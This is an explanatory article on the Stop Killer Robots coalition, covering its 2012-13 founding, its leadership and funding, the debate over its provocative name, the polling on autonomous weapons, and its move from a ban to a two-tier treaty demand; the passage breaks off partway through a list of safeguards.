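# The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: its coalition, its name and its strategy since 2013

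## What is the campaign, and who founded it?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven NGOs founded it in New York in October 2012 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it launched publicly in London in April 2013. Most of the founders had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. They called their approach humanitarian disarmament, meaning arms control intended to prevent human suffering. NGOs taking this approach typically work with willing states.

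An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *Killer Robots*, an overview by Human Rights Watch, the NGO that coordinated the campaign until 2021, distinguishes these weapons by their use of sensor readings to select targets, with no human input at that point. Some have been in service for years, within narrow limits of time, place and target. For example, the Phalanx system on British warships has an automatic mode for stopping incoming missiles, and a human operator oversees it.

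A remotely piloted drone differs from a killer robot because a person still decides what to target and when to fire. Steve Goose, then director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, explained this distinction at the campaign's first conference, according to Mary Wareham's *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). The campaign chose not to seek a ban on armed drones. This made some participants uneasy, because opposing the removal of human control could sound like approving of any weapon that a person controlled.

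States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva and restrict particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol, from 1995, bans lasers that blind permanently. The CCW works by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no state party objects, so any military power in the CCW can veto a treaty there. Even the modest first step, a four-day meeting of experts on what UN documents call "lethal autonomous weapons systems", needed consensus. In *Our first year of campaigning*, members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recalled their relief when the 117 states parties approved that meeting in November 2013.

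### From a group of academics to a coalition

The earliest warnings came from academics, some of whom had called for a ban since at least 2004. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, began raising the issue in the press. Two years later Sharkey, the philosopher Peter Asaro, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and their colleague Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Sharkey argued that robots could not tell a soldier from a civilian or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, as the law of war requires, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for what they did. He also feared an arms race, and swarms of machines whose programs might interact in unforeseen ways. Few people outside the field responded, and Sharkey told the London conference in 2013 that raising the alarm had mostly felt like "shouting down a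 wind tunnel".

In March 2012 Article 36 became the first NGO to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Two veterans of the cluster-munition campaign had set up the small British organisation the year before. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes based their case on a comparison with landmines. A mine responds with force to the pressure of a foot, as an autonomous weapon might to a shape on an infrared sensor. They argued that the problem with both is the automatic violent response to a signal, however simple or advanced the machine.

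Human Rights Watch then invited about a dozen activists to New York, as Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton*. They met on 19 October 2012 and agreed to form a campaign. According to the campaign, the seven organisations present were Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi (now PAX), the Nobel Women's Initiative, and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

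*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Laura Breen, 2019) dates the meeting to 17 November and lists Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and SEHLAC, a Latin American network, instead of ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash. The campaign's version has better support. The campaign published the October date only six months after the meeting, in *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). Article 36 also places the meeting in October, in *Killer robots debate gets serious*. The seven organisations on the campaign's list, plus two that joined later, are exactly the Steering Committee that the campaign presented in London.

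The campaign's two-day launch began on 22 April 2013, when about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs met at Amnesty International UK's offices to plan the work. They readily agreed that people must keep control over attacks but found it much harder to define control. Participants in one workshop noted that a person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on adds very little. The next day the organisers held a news conference and briefed parliamentarians, and a "friendly" robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The organisers demanded a preemptive ban, agreed before the weapons were in use, that would cover development, production and use.

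Nine organisations sat on the first Steering Committee, the campaign's main decision-making body.

| Organisation | What it brought | When it joined |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | The coordinator, and experience from the landmine, cluster-munition and blinding-laser bans | New York meeting |
| ICRAC | Roboticists, scientists, ethicists and lawyers who knew the technology | New York meeting |
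| Article 36 (UK) | The first NGO call for a ban; its director had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition from 2004 to 2011 | New York meeting |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | The public standing of women who had won the peace prize | New York meeting |
| IKV Pax Christi (Netherlands) | A 2011 report on drones and robots in war; a co-founder of the Cluster Munition Coalition | New York meeting |
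| Mines Action Canada | A coalition of over 35 Canadian NGOs with roots in the landmine campaign | New York meeting |
| Pugwash Conferences | A long-standing effort to eliminate nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | New York meeting |
| Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | Experience of persuading the Japanese government to join the landmine treaty | Soon afterwards |
| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | The world's oldest women's peace organisation, with a programme of total disarmament | Soon afterwards |

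Jody Williams was one of the two people who tied this group most closely to the landmine campaign. She had coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with it. In 2006 she and five other laureates founded the Nobel Women's Initiative. Williams learned of research into autonomous weapons while writing an article about drones. She published a demand for a ban in April 2011, almost a year before Article 36's call. She then began sounding out NGOs about a joint campaign, and was one of its main spokespeople at the launch. She told the London conference that this work would be harder than banning landmines.

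Wareham, a New Zealander, coordinated the campaign from day to day until March 2021. She had assisted Williams on landmines in 1996 and 1997, then spent eight years at Human Rights Watch, where she coordinated the project that monitors compliance with the landmine treaty. From 2006 to 2008 she worked on cluster munitions and the arms trade for Oxfam New Zealand. She was back at Human Rights Watch when the campaign began.

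### Why take up a weapon with no victims yet?

The earlier campaigns had put injured people in front of diplomats. Laura Boillot of Article 36, who had worked on cluster munitions, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that this was impossible with killer robots "because these weapons haven't been used". In Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), Paul Hannon, then the organization's head, drew on the experience of landmines to argue that campaigners should not wait for a global crisis before acting. That argument would also justify campaigns against many other weapons, and scholars have looked for a more specific reason.

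Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, points to gatekeepers, organisations so central and well regarded that others wait for their lead. On the day Human Rights Watch published its report *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross was the most important factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, for World Politics Review, she wrote that the advocacy community had virtually ignored the academics for years. Within a month of *Losing Humanity*, nine well-known organisations were on the Steering Committee, and by mid-May 2013 the campaign had 29 members.

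Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this gives too much weight to the large organisations. In their account, NGOs that have run a campaign together already have trust, contacts and shared routines, so it is easier to use the same coalition against a new weapon than to build another. Individual professionals take their methods with them when they change NGOs. A new campaign therefore starts when people have finished the last one, whether or not governments are ready. The professionals also compete to start a campaign first, because whoever does so decides how to present the issue.

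To test this, they compared six campaigns, against landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas, and killer robots. They took the partner organisations listed on each campaign's website and mapped the links between those organisations' sites to score how central each NGO was. They then interviewed people at the high-scoring NGOs, asked them who else had mattered, and traced careers through campaign documents and LinkedIn and Facebook profiles. Much the same organisations and people turned up each time. Of the eight organisations they counted on the killer robots committee in 2013, seven had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been.

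The interviews also complicate the gatekeeper story. Wareham told the interviewers that autonomous weapons first appeared in a Human Rights Watch planning memo in October 2011, which circulated for about a year without urgency. They write that Human Rights Watch began work on its report only after Article 36 had made its public call. They also reread a September 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Carpenter treats as a turning point. Kellenberger had asked the audience to consider whether such weapons might reduce civilian casualties, which is not a call to ban them.

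Their account of the founding also has weaknesses. Links between websites can show which NGOs are connected, but not who persuaded whom in 2012. They write that Human Rights Watch approached Sharkey only after the decision to launch, yet the campaign lists ICRAC among the seven groups that made the decision. They also say that a ban suited the disarmament professionals, while ICRAC wanted regulation. But Sharkey had called for a prohibition in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, and ICRAC supported a ban at the launch.

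The network account better explains who came to New York. Seven organisations had agreed to campaign before *Losing Humanity* appeared, so the report cannot have persuaded them to join, and most of them knew one another from earlier work. Carpenter's account better explains the years before that. ICRAC had the argument and the expertise from 2009 but made almost no progress until a large organisation called a meeting.

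Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen warn that competition to be first can push NGOs into launching a campaign before it has the money, staff or political backing to succeed. By 2017 the campaigns on killer robots, nuclear weapons and explosive weapons were drawing on the same limited funds, and Wareham told them that funding "has just been dropping off". No government had sponsored action on killer robots as Canada had on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions. They also suspected that some Steering Committee members were committed mainly in name. On the disarmament website of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, they counted 228 mentions of "nuclear ban negotiations" and 28 of "killer robots". But they made that count in June 2017, while states were negotiating the nuclear ban treaty, so it probably exaggerates how much the League neglected killer robots.

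### From Human Rights Watch to a Geneva secretariat

In March 2021 Wareham moved home to New Zealand and handed the campaign to its own staff team, though she stayed at Human Rights Watch. For several years Mines Action Canada managed the campaign's money and employed its staff. The campaign registered as a Swiss association in 2023, but the association had no funds or employees until August 2025, when it took over operations from a secretariat in Geneva. Nicole van Rooijen became executive director in January 2025 after more than a decade at the International Committee of the Red Cross, most recently as head of protection for Asia and the Pacific.

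The campaign remains a small operation. Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page listed five staff members and a consultant in October 2026. Of the five, three worked from London, one from Ontario and one, van Rooijen, from Geneva. The Steering Committee had grown from nine organisations to twelve. Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, Mines Action Canada and PAX remained from the original nine, but Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative was no longer a member. The newcomers included Amnesty International, Privacy International and a Nigerian youth organisation.

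Membership has grown much faster than the staff. The campaign had 48 member NGOs in 23 countries in November 2013 and 172 in 62 countries when Wareham stepped down. By the end of 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* (2025), it had 301 in 76 countries. These totals measure the campaign's breadth better than its strength, because a member may do a great deal or very little. At the launch, an NGO could join if it supported the ban and was willing to do something to promote it.

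The annual report also contains the new association's first accounts, which cover only five months because operations began in August. The association took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs, 721,000 from donations and 478,000 from grants. It spent roughly 481,000, with media and communications (111,000) and staff (106,000) the largest items, and ended the year with a surplus of 735,000. The surplus may reflect money that arrived before the campaign had time to spend it. Most of the funding came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, an umbrella body that distributes other donors' gifts. The city and canton of Geneva also give support.

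## Why did it say "killer robots", and did the name help?

The campaign's founders chose the phrase to provoke. Human Rights Watch titled its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. Wareham explained in Nextgov's *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* (2014) that the last two words were there "to be provocative and get attention". She called this "shameless campaigning and advocacy", but thought it a good way to start the conversation. She also expected the phrase to embarrass opponents, because "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot".

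The campaign chose a name that makes weapons sound harsher. Armed forces also choose names for effect, but usually to make a weapon sound gentler. The same article gives the example of the Peacekeeper, an American missile that could carry up to 3,000 kilotons of warheads.

*Losing Humanity* also separated the issue from drones. Until then, Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva, people had tended to treat the two as one issue. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by a person's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only what a person has selected. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. The report concentrated on fully autonomous weapons. "Killer robot" suited that division because it suggests a machine acting alone.

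Human Rights Watch also narrowed the argument. Earlier critics had warned that robots would make wars more likely, or had argued that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. The report relied mainly on the need to protect civilians, the argument Carpenter thought most likely to interest militaries and experts in humanitarian law. A commenter on her post preferred the argument about rights, and called civilian protection a weak foundation because it would draw campaigners into endless disputes about what machines could do. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners use whichever part of a case will persuade the audience they need.

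The campaign's supporters did not share one definition of a killer robot. Wareham told Nextgov that there had been "a push away from" a single definition. Human Rights Watch counted any robot that could choose to use force against a person, lethal or not. Clearpath Robotics, which endorsed the campaign in August 2014, counted only robots that could decide to use lethal force. Clearpath had the Canadian and American militaries as clients, so it had more reason to want a narrow definition. The loose name let both organisations oppose killer robots without first agreeing on what a treaty should cover.

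The "friendly robot" that handed out stickers in Parliament Square gave photographers something to photograph, which mattered for a campaign with no injured survivors to present. A picture published by Human Rights Watch shows Bonnie Docherty, one of its senior researchers, beside the robot at the 2013 launch, and another shows the robot at the United Nations in New York in October 2019. Wareham used films in the same way. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), an academic article based on interviews with campaign leaders and observation of their events, cites her 2014 post "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

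### Too frightening or too silly?

Critics made opposite complaints about this language. In Forbes in February 2013, Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics" that simplified a complex legal, moral and technical question. Karlin Lillington thought the name was more likely to make people laugh. In *A very serious issue lies behind the 'killer robots' mockery*, published in The Irish Times in 2015, she supported the campaign's aims but worried that its name turned them into a "silly season topic". Worse, she thought, some people might look forward to weapons that brought their favourite films and games to life.

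Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath's chief technology officer, partly agreed with the critics. He told Nextgov that the term was "a little bit sensationalist" and not specific enough for an engineer, but that he would use it if society needed it to address the issue. Carpenter defended the campaign more firmly on Duck of Minerva. She wrote that campaigners simplified in press releases and kept the detail for their reports, as all good campaigns do. She also pointed out that McNeal's charge depended on the factual claim that people fear these weapons more when someone calls them killer robots.

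She tested that claim in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 Americans, run by the polling firm YouGov. She asked them how they felt about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half read a version in dry military language that stressed "weapons", and half read about "lethal robots". She also asked about the campaign, described to half the sample as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and to the other half as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference to the answers, and any difference was within the margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons, including nearly 40% of the sample who opposed them strongly, and a majority backed a ban campaign under either name.

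The survey is good evidence against McNeal, but it has limits. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. It also measured people's reactions to a phrase they had just read, not the effect of years of headlines.

The survey result is weaker evidence against Lillington. Carpenter took it to mean that the label neither frightened people nor put them off. But someone can tell a pollster that they oppose killer robots and still find the subject comic. To test for ridicule, pollsters would have to ask people how seriously they took the issue, or whether they would do anything about it.

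Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later tested whether science fiction influenced opinion on autonomous weapons, and described the results on the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had been reminded of the films beforehand. The reminder had no significant effect overall. Neither did the words "killer robots", even after Carpenter and Young allowed for other influences on opinion.

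Heavy viewers of science fiction, however, opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and more strongly still if they were asked about films first. Lillington had feared the opposite from film fans. But these viewers were a small group who chose what they watched, so the films may not be why they were more opposed to begin with.

### What the campaign's polls can show

The campaign has a legal as well as a political reason to care about public opinion. Where no specific treaty applies, the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the laws of war, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". *Losing Humanity* appealed to the clause. In Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, last updated in February 2020, Docherty and Matthew Griechen of Harvard Law School cited a poll as one sign of what the public conscience required.

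The market research company Ipsos ran that poll for the campaign in 26 countries in December 2018, and another in 28 countries two years later. Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and that these could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how people felt about their use in war. The question did not contain the words "killer robots", so the label cannot have produced the answers directly, although some respondents had probably come across it in the news.

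Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019) reports that 61% of respondents opposed fully autonomous weapons in 2018 and 22% favoured them. Opposition was 56% in a similar survey in January 2017. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports a later poll of 20,505 adults, with 61% opposed and 21% in favour. Of the opponents, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% feared technical failures. India was the only country with a majority in favour, at 56%.

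The campaign presented these figures fairly but favourably. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) gives 62%, while Ipsos gives 61%. It adds that 75% of people "with a firm opinion" were opposed, which is accurate but leaves out the undecided. Wareham used the poll to argue that the public was telling political leaders to act.

The samples were weakest in ten of the 28 countries, where the people Ipsos reached were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Those ten included some of the countries that matter most: China, India, Israel, Russia and Turkey, all of which Amnesty International (2021) lists among the states investing heavily in autonomous systems.

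People can also dislike a weapon without wanting a treaty against it. The campaign asked about a ban in another survey, which YouGov conducted in ten European countries. Swissinfo's *Poll* reports 72% support in Switzerland, 80% in the Netherlands and 81% in Ireland. Across the ten countries, only 13% thought their government should not support a ban. None of these polls shows how much people cared or whether the issue would change their vote.

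The polls also don't show whether people would keep their opinions after hearing counterarguments. The political scientist Michael Horowitz asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question and found 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. When he asked other respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops, or would work better than the alternatives, support rose. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

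Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had given respondents only reasons to like the weapons. None had to imagine one malfunctioning or killing civilians. She also argued that conscience is what holds people back when they have practical reasons to go ahead, so a researcher who supplies such reasons is measuring something else. Horowitz answered in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he wanted to know how the arguments likely to arise in politics would affect opposition, and that he and Carpenter agreed on much of what his data showed.

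Carpenter was right that the test was one-sided. But Horowitz's version is closer to what the campaign would face in a real debate, because any government defending these weapons would say they protect its soldiers' lives. In a later experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues varied what they told people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The information about risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Together, the experiments suggest that information about the weapons affects opinion more than their name does.

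### Newspapers and diplomats

The campaign aimed the name more at journalists than at the public. Carpenter reported that campaigners she had spoken to saw it mainly as a way to engage the media, and she thought it had worked. Some coverage from 2021 suggests she was right. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024) links to ten news articles from that year, and eight have "killer robots" or the French "robots tueurs" in their web addresses. They include stories by Reuters, the Guardian and Al Jazeera. But the campaign picked those articles, and they cannot show how much coverage a plainer name would have received.

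The attention also brought some distortion. In 2015 more than 2,000 scientists and technologists signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Lillington quoted one headline about it, "Ban Killer Robots Before They Take Over". The signatories were worried about what governments, terrorists and criminals would do with these weapons, and had not warned that robots would take over.

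The name's effect on diplomats is the hardest to establish, and no survey or experiment described here measured it. UN documents kept their more formal term, and the *Campaigner's Kit* used the official and popular terms interchangeably. The kit also offered a positive version of the goal, to "retain meaningful human control" over weapons and the use of force, which a government can more easily adopt in a formal statement.

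Wareham may well have been right that no government wanted to seem in favour of killer robots, but governments could oppose a treaty without defending the weapons. Amnesty International said that Russia, Israel and the United States were holding up progress in 2021, arguing that new law would be premature.

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) are more critical. In *When stigmatization does not work*, they argue that the campaign relied too heavily on presenting the weapons as a security threat, and note that a decade of doing so had not produced a ban. But the lack of a ban is weak evidence about the name, because the CCW's consensus rule meant a few military powers could have blocked a treaty whatever the campaign had called itself.

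### A new look for the same name

In October 2021 the campaign launched a new brand, website and video, and shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots. The longer name still appears in the governance section of the *Annual Report 2021*.

*Stop Killer Robots*, a case study by Fat Beehive, the design agency behind the change, calls the old look dated, with a "dystopian feel" aimed solely at young men such as gamers. An agency has an interest in making the old work look bad, but the campaign had reasons to want a broader audience. It now hoped to reach Generation Z and millennials, including young activists and technology workers. It also most needed to persuade younger people, since 54% of adults under 35 opposed autonomous weapons in the Ipsos poll that ended in January 2021, compared with 69% of those aged 50 to 74.

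Fat Beehive looked to brands popular with young people, such as the clothing app Depop and the oat-milk company Oatly. The new logo, a circular full stop that alluded to the peace symbol, came in eight languages and six colours. Photographs of people became warmer. The designers also wrote in two voices, one human and one robotic, each with its own typeface.

The first big action under the new brand was still playful. On 2 November 2021 the campaign and Amnesty International released Escape the Scan, a filter for Instagram and Facebook in which users tried to dodge a killer robot's scan before time ran out. They also put a large version in a London shopping centre for two weeks. In a press sheet, Stop Killer Robots (2021) called the filter "a bit of fun" but warned that a person targeted by a real autonomous weapon would probably have no escape. The accompanying petition gained 17,000 signatures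 in four weeks. The annual report to March 2022 gives the total only as more than 20,000, so interest seems to have faded quickly.

A newer theme, digital dehumanisation, was already in use before the redesign. On the campaign's website, *Digital Dehumanisation* defines the term as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. Isabelle Jones, then the campaign's outreach manager, had set out the idea earlier in 2021. Jones wrote in *Digital Dehumanisation* that killer robots would process people rather than see them, and placed the weapons at the far end of a range of technologies that included facial recognition and predictive policing. In December 2022 the campaign began a separate public education project on the theme, with six videos hosted by Hayley Ramsay-Jones of the Buddhist organisation SGI.

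Killer robots had no known victims when the campaign began, but the theme of "digital dehumanisation" let campaigners point to people whom automated systems were already misidentifying. In its release for Escape the Scan, Amnesty International cited recognition technologies that fail to recognise women, people of colour and people with disabilities. The theme also moved the campaign closer to the argument that Carpenter's commenter had preferred in 2012. Making a machine accurate may answer an objection to its mistakes, but it does not answer the objection to reducing a person to data. The theme's weakness is that, unlike "killer robots", it needs explaining.

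In 2026 the campaign's home page still carried the name Stop Killer Robots, with the slogan "Less autonomy. More humanity." Its mission statement now commits it to countering digital dehumanisation as well as seeking a treaty. In its 2025 annual report, the campaign announced that it had widened its work to AI systems that help people choose targets. It had begun to speak of a "pipeline of harm", which starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent and can end in an attack. Late in 2025 it published an interview about Lavender and Habsora, two decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Such systems recommend targets to people, so they are not killer robots in the campaign's sense of the term. The name had helped to distinguish a new issue from drones in 2012, but by 2025 it described only part of what the campaign opposed.

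## What treaty does it want, and does the landmine model fit?

At its launch in April 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, through a treaty reinforced by national laws. For several years its leaders rejected anything narrower. Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote that none of the many alternatives to an absolute ban could deal with all the dangers. In Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*, Wareham warned that partial bans could become "rabbit holes". The campaign now wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others, but its plan for getting a treaty has changed much less than its demands.

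### The landmine model

The founders took that plan from earlier campaigns. In *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons*, Goose named as models the campaigns that won bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

The landmine and cluster-munition campaigns followed much the same steps. NGOs stigmatised the weapon by publicising the harm it did to civilians. Sympathetic states sought strong rules in the CCW, but a few other states used the consensus rule to block them. In each case, one government then invited willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, with no veto, and they agreed a treaty that the major military powers did not join. Campaigners counted on the stigma to restrain those powers anyway.

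The landmine history in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) shows that this could happen quickly. The CCW's first review conference in the mid-1990s produced only a complicated set of limits on landmines. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning landmines. Only states that had committed to a treaty could participate fully in the final talks, though others could observe. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, but the states never had to use that rule. In December 1997, 121 states signed the treaty.

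Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions on the last day of the CCW's 2006 review conference, and 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties. Even so, Human Rights Watch credited the landmine treaty with the destruction of more than 55 million mines by 2022 and reported that many countries outside the cluster-munition treaty were phasing out their stocks. Human Rights Watch helped lead both campaigns and has a stake in calling them successes, but Carpenter also thinks the treaties changed how non-members behave.

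Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, doubted that autonomous weapons would be banned as landmines were. Everyone knew what a landmine was, so states could agree to a ban first and settle the definition later. Mines had also injured thousands of people, whom campaigners could photograph. Most importantly, armies had found other ways to do what mines did, so the major powers had little reason to fight the ban. By contrast, an autonomous weapon might react faster than any person and keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, and a state without such weapons could lose to one that had them.

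The difference in military value is a particular problem for the last step of the model. Stigma can persuade a government to give up a weapon it hardly needs, but the landmine treaty is not much evidence that stigma would stop a government from using a weapon it thought could decide a war.

### Were blinding lasers a better precedent?

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers looks more encouraging, because states agreed it inside the CCW while the weapon was still in development. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began with four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and later publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also appealed to self-interest by arguing that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and the experts thought that rich countries would have the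 weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. This helped convince armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued against this precedent in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She pointed out that the protocol covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies knew exactly what they were giving up. They could still use lasers for aiming, and could dazzle enemies temporarily instead of blinding them. She listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed, such as a clear scope and violations that others can detect. Autonomous weapons clearly met only one, an active public campaign.

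Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way that blinding lasers would not, and argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that this potential also made states less willing to agree to a ban. She still wanted new law, and noted that states will sometimes regulate a weapon they refuse to prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons. The campaign later moved partly towards that view.

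### The arguments over a treaty

At the launch, campaigners repeated Sharkey's warning that machines could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They also argued that if nobody knew who was responsible for an attack, the commander, the programmer and the maker of a faulty sensor might all have less reason to prevent harm, and victims might never see anyone punished. A third argument, based on human dignity, is that a machine cannot understand the value of the lives it takes.

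Many governments reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. Docherty (2020) argued in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of answers to common questions, that the drafters of those laws had human decision-makers in mind. She added that a new treaty would cover development and production as well as use, and policing as well as war. The second argument is harder to dismiss, because the existing rules would leave gaps in these areas even if they worked well on the battlefield.

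Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, objected that a ban was premature, out of concern for the same civilians the campaign wants to protect. In *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and argued that technology should reduce it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he wrote that there might even be a moral duty to use autonomous weapons if they turned out to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He also accepted that states should ban the technology if research showed that it could not reduce such harm.

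Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* answers that people once made similar claims for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that Arkin is wrong about robots. Docherty's answer is better. She wrote that even if a machine could match human judgement, the law expects a human to apply it, and it would arguably be unjust to blame someone for a system they could not control. But if the machines did save civilians, the campaign would have to argue that dignity and accountability were worth the additional deaths.

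Chris Jenks, a law professor who had worked on drones for the Pentagon, said that the campaign was trying to prevent something that already existed. He told Inverse that the campaign's definition of its target, weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", would cover automated defences such as the American Patriot missile system. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a British jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. More than 30 militaries had used defensive systems of this general kind, according to the summary of his talk in Oxford Faculty of Law's *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*.

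Wareham told Inverse that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the scope of the ban, and that governments would decide the definitions. Her reply was weak because she did not explain what excluded Patriot. In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, Jenks (2016) proposed a moratorium on systems designed mainly to kill people, which would have spared most missile defences. The campaign eventually adopted a similar distinction.

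### A function that almost any weapon could have

In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer examined why the methods of earlier campaigns were working less well against killer robots. Sauer was a sympathetic critic, as a member of ICRAC, one of the campaign's founders. The two compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, looking at how each presented its weapon, whom it mobilised and where it sought a treaty. They found little wrong with the mobilising, since the campaign had influential NGOs, expert allies and good access to diplomats.

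They worried more about how the campaign presented the weapon. Landmine campaigners had data from field hospitals, pictures of people who had lost limbs, and evidence that mines kept farmers off their land. Anyone could imagine being blinded by a laser. Autonomous weapons leave no characteristic injury, because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons. The same aircraft might attack under remote control one day and autonomously the next, and look the same from outside. Campaigners therefore had no clear category of weapon to stigmatise. Their argument that the weapons endangered civilians might also weaken as the technology improved.

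The first of Rosert and Sauer's three recommendations was to object to the weapons mainly on grounds of human dignity, because better sensors cannot overcome that objection. The campaign has partly followed this advice. Its "digital dehumanisation" theme and its demand to outlaw weapons that target people both rest on dignity, but it still uses the older legal arguments.

Their second recommendation was to demand a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, instead of a ban on a type of weapon. The campaign had already proposed such a duty in November 2019, as they acknowledged, though it still wanted prohibitions as well. Finally, they urged campaigners to press for majority voting in the CCW, since consensus is a custom there and the convention does not require it. The campaign came close to this position only in 2026, after years in which its leading members had talked mostly about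 moving to another forum.

### From a ban to two tiers

The coalition's demand changed over about two years. In March 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) still wanted a ban, but said the treaty should also establish a principle of meaningful human control. That October its Silicon Valley lead, Kosmyna (2019), told a UN committee that the coalition was working to "preemptively ban" the weapons. A month later, the Campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Docherty prepared with her Harvard students, set out a more complicated treaty.

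The proposed treaty would begin with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. It would then prohibit weapons that are unacceptable by design and set rules to keep people in control of all other weapons that select targets from sensor readings. The paper said the prohibitions "could" extend to weapons that target people, but in Docherty's answers three months later, the treaty prohibited them outright. By November 2021, Stop Killer Robots was asking governments to adopt this combination as national policy in *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), its guide for policy makers.

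Diplomats call this a two-tier approach: prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It depends on what counts as meaningful control. Switching a weapon on is not enough. The 2019 paper describes three kinds of safeguard:

- **Decision-making:** the operator understands the weapon and its surroundings, and has time to think.
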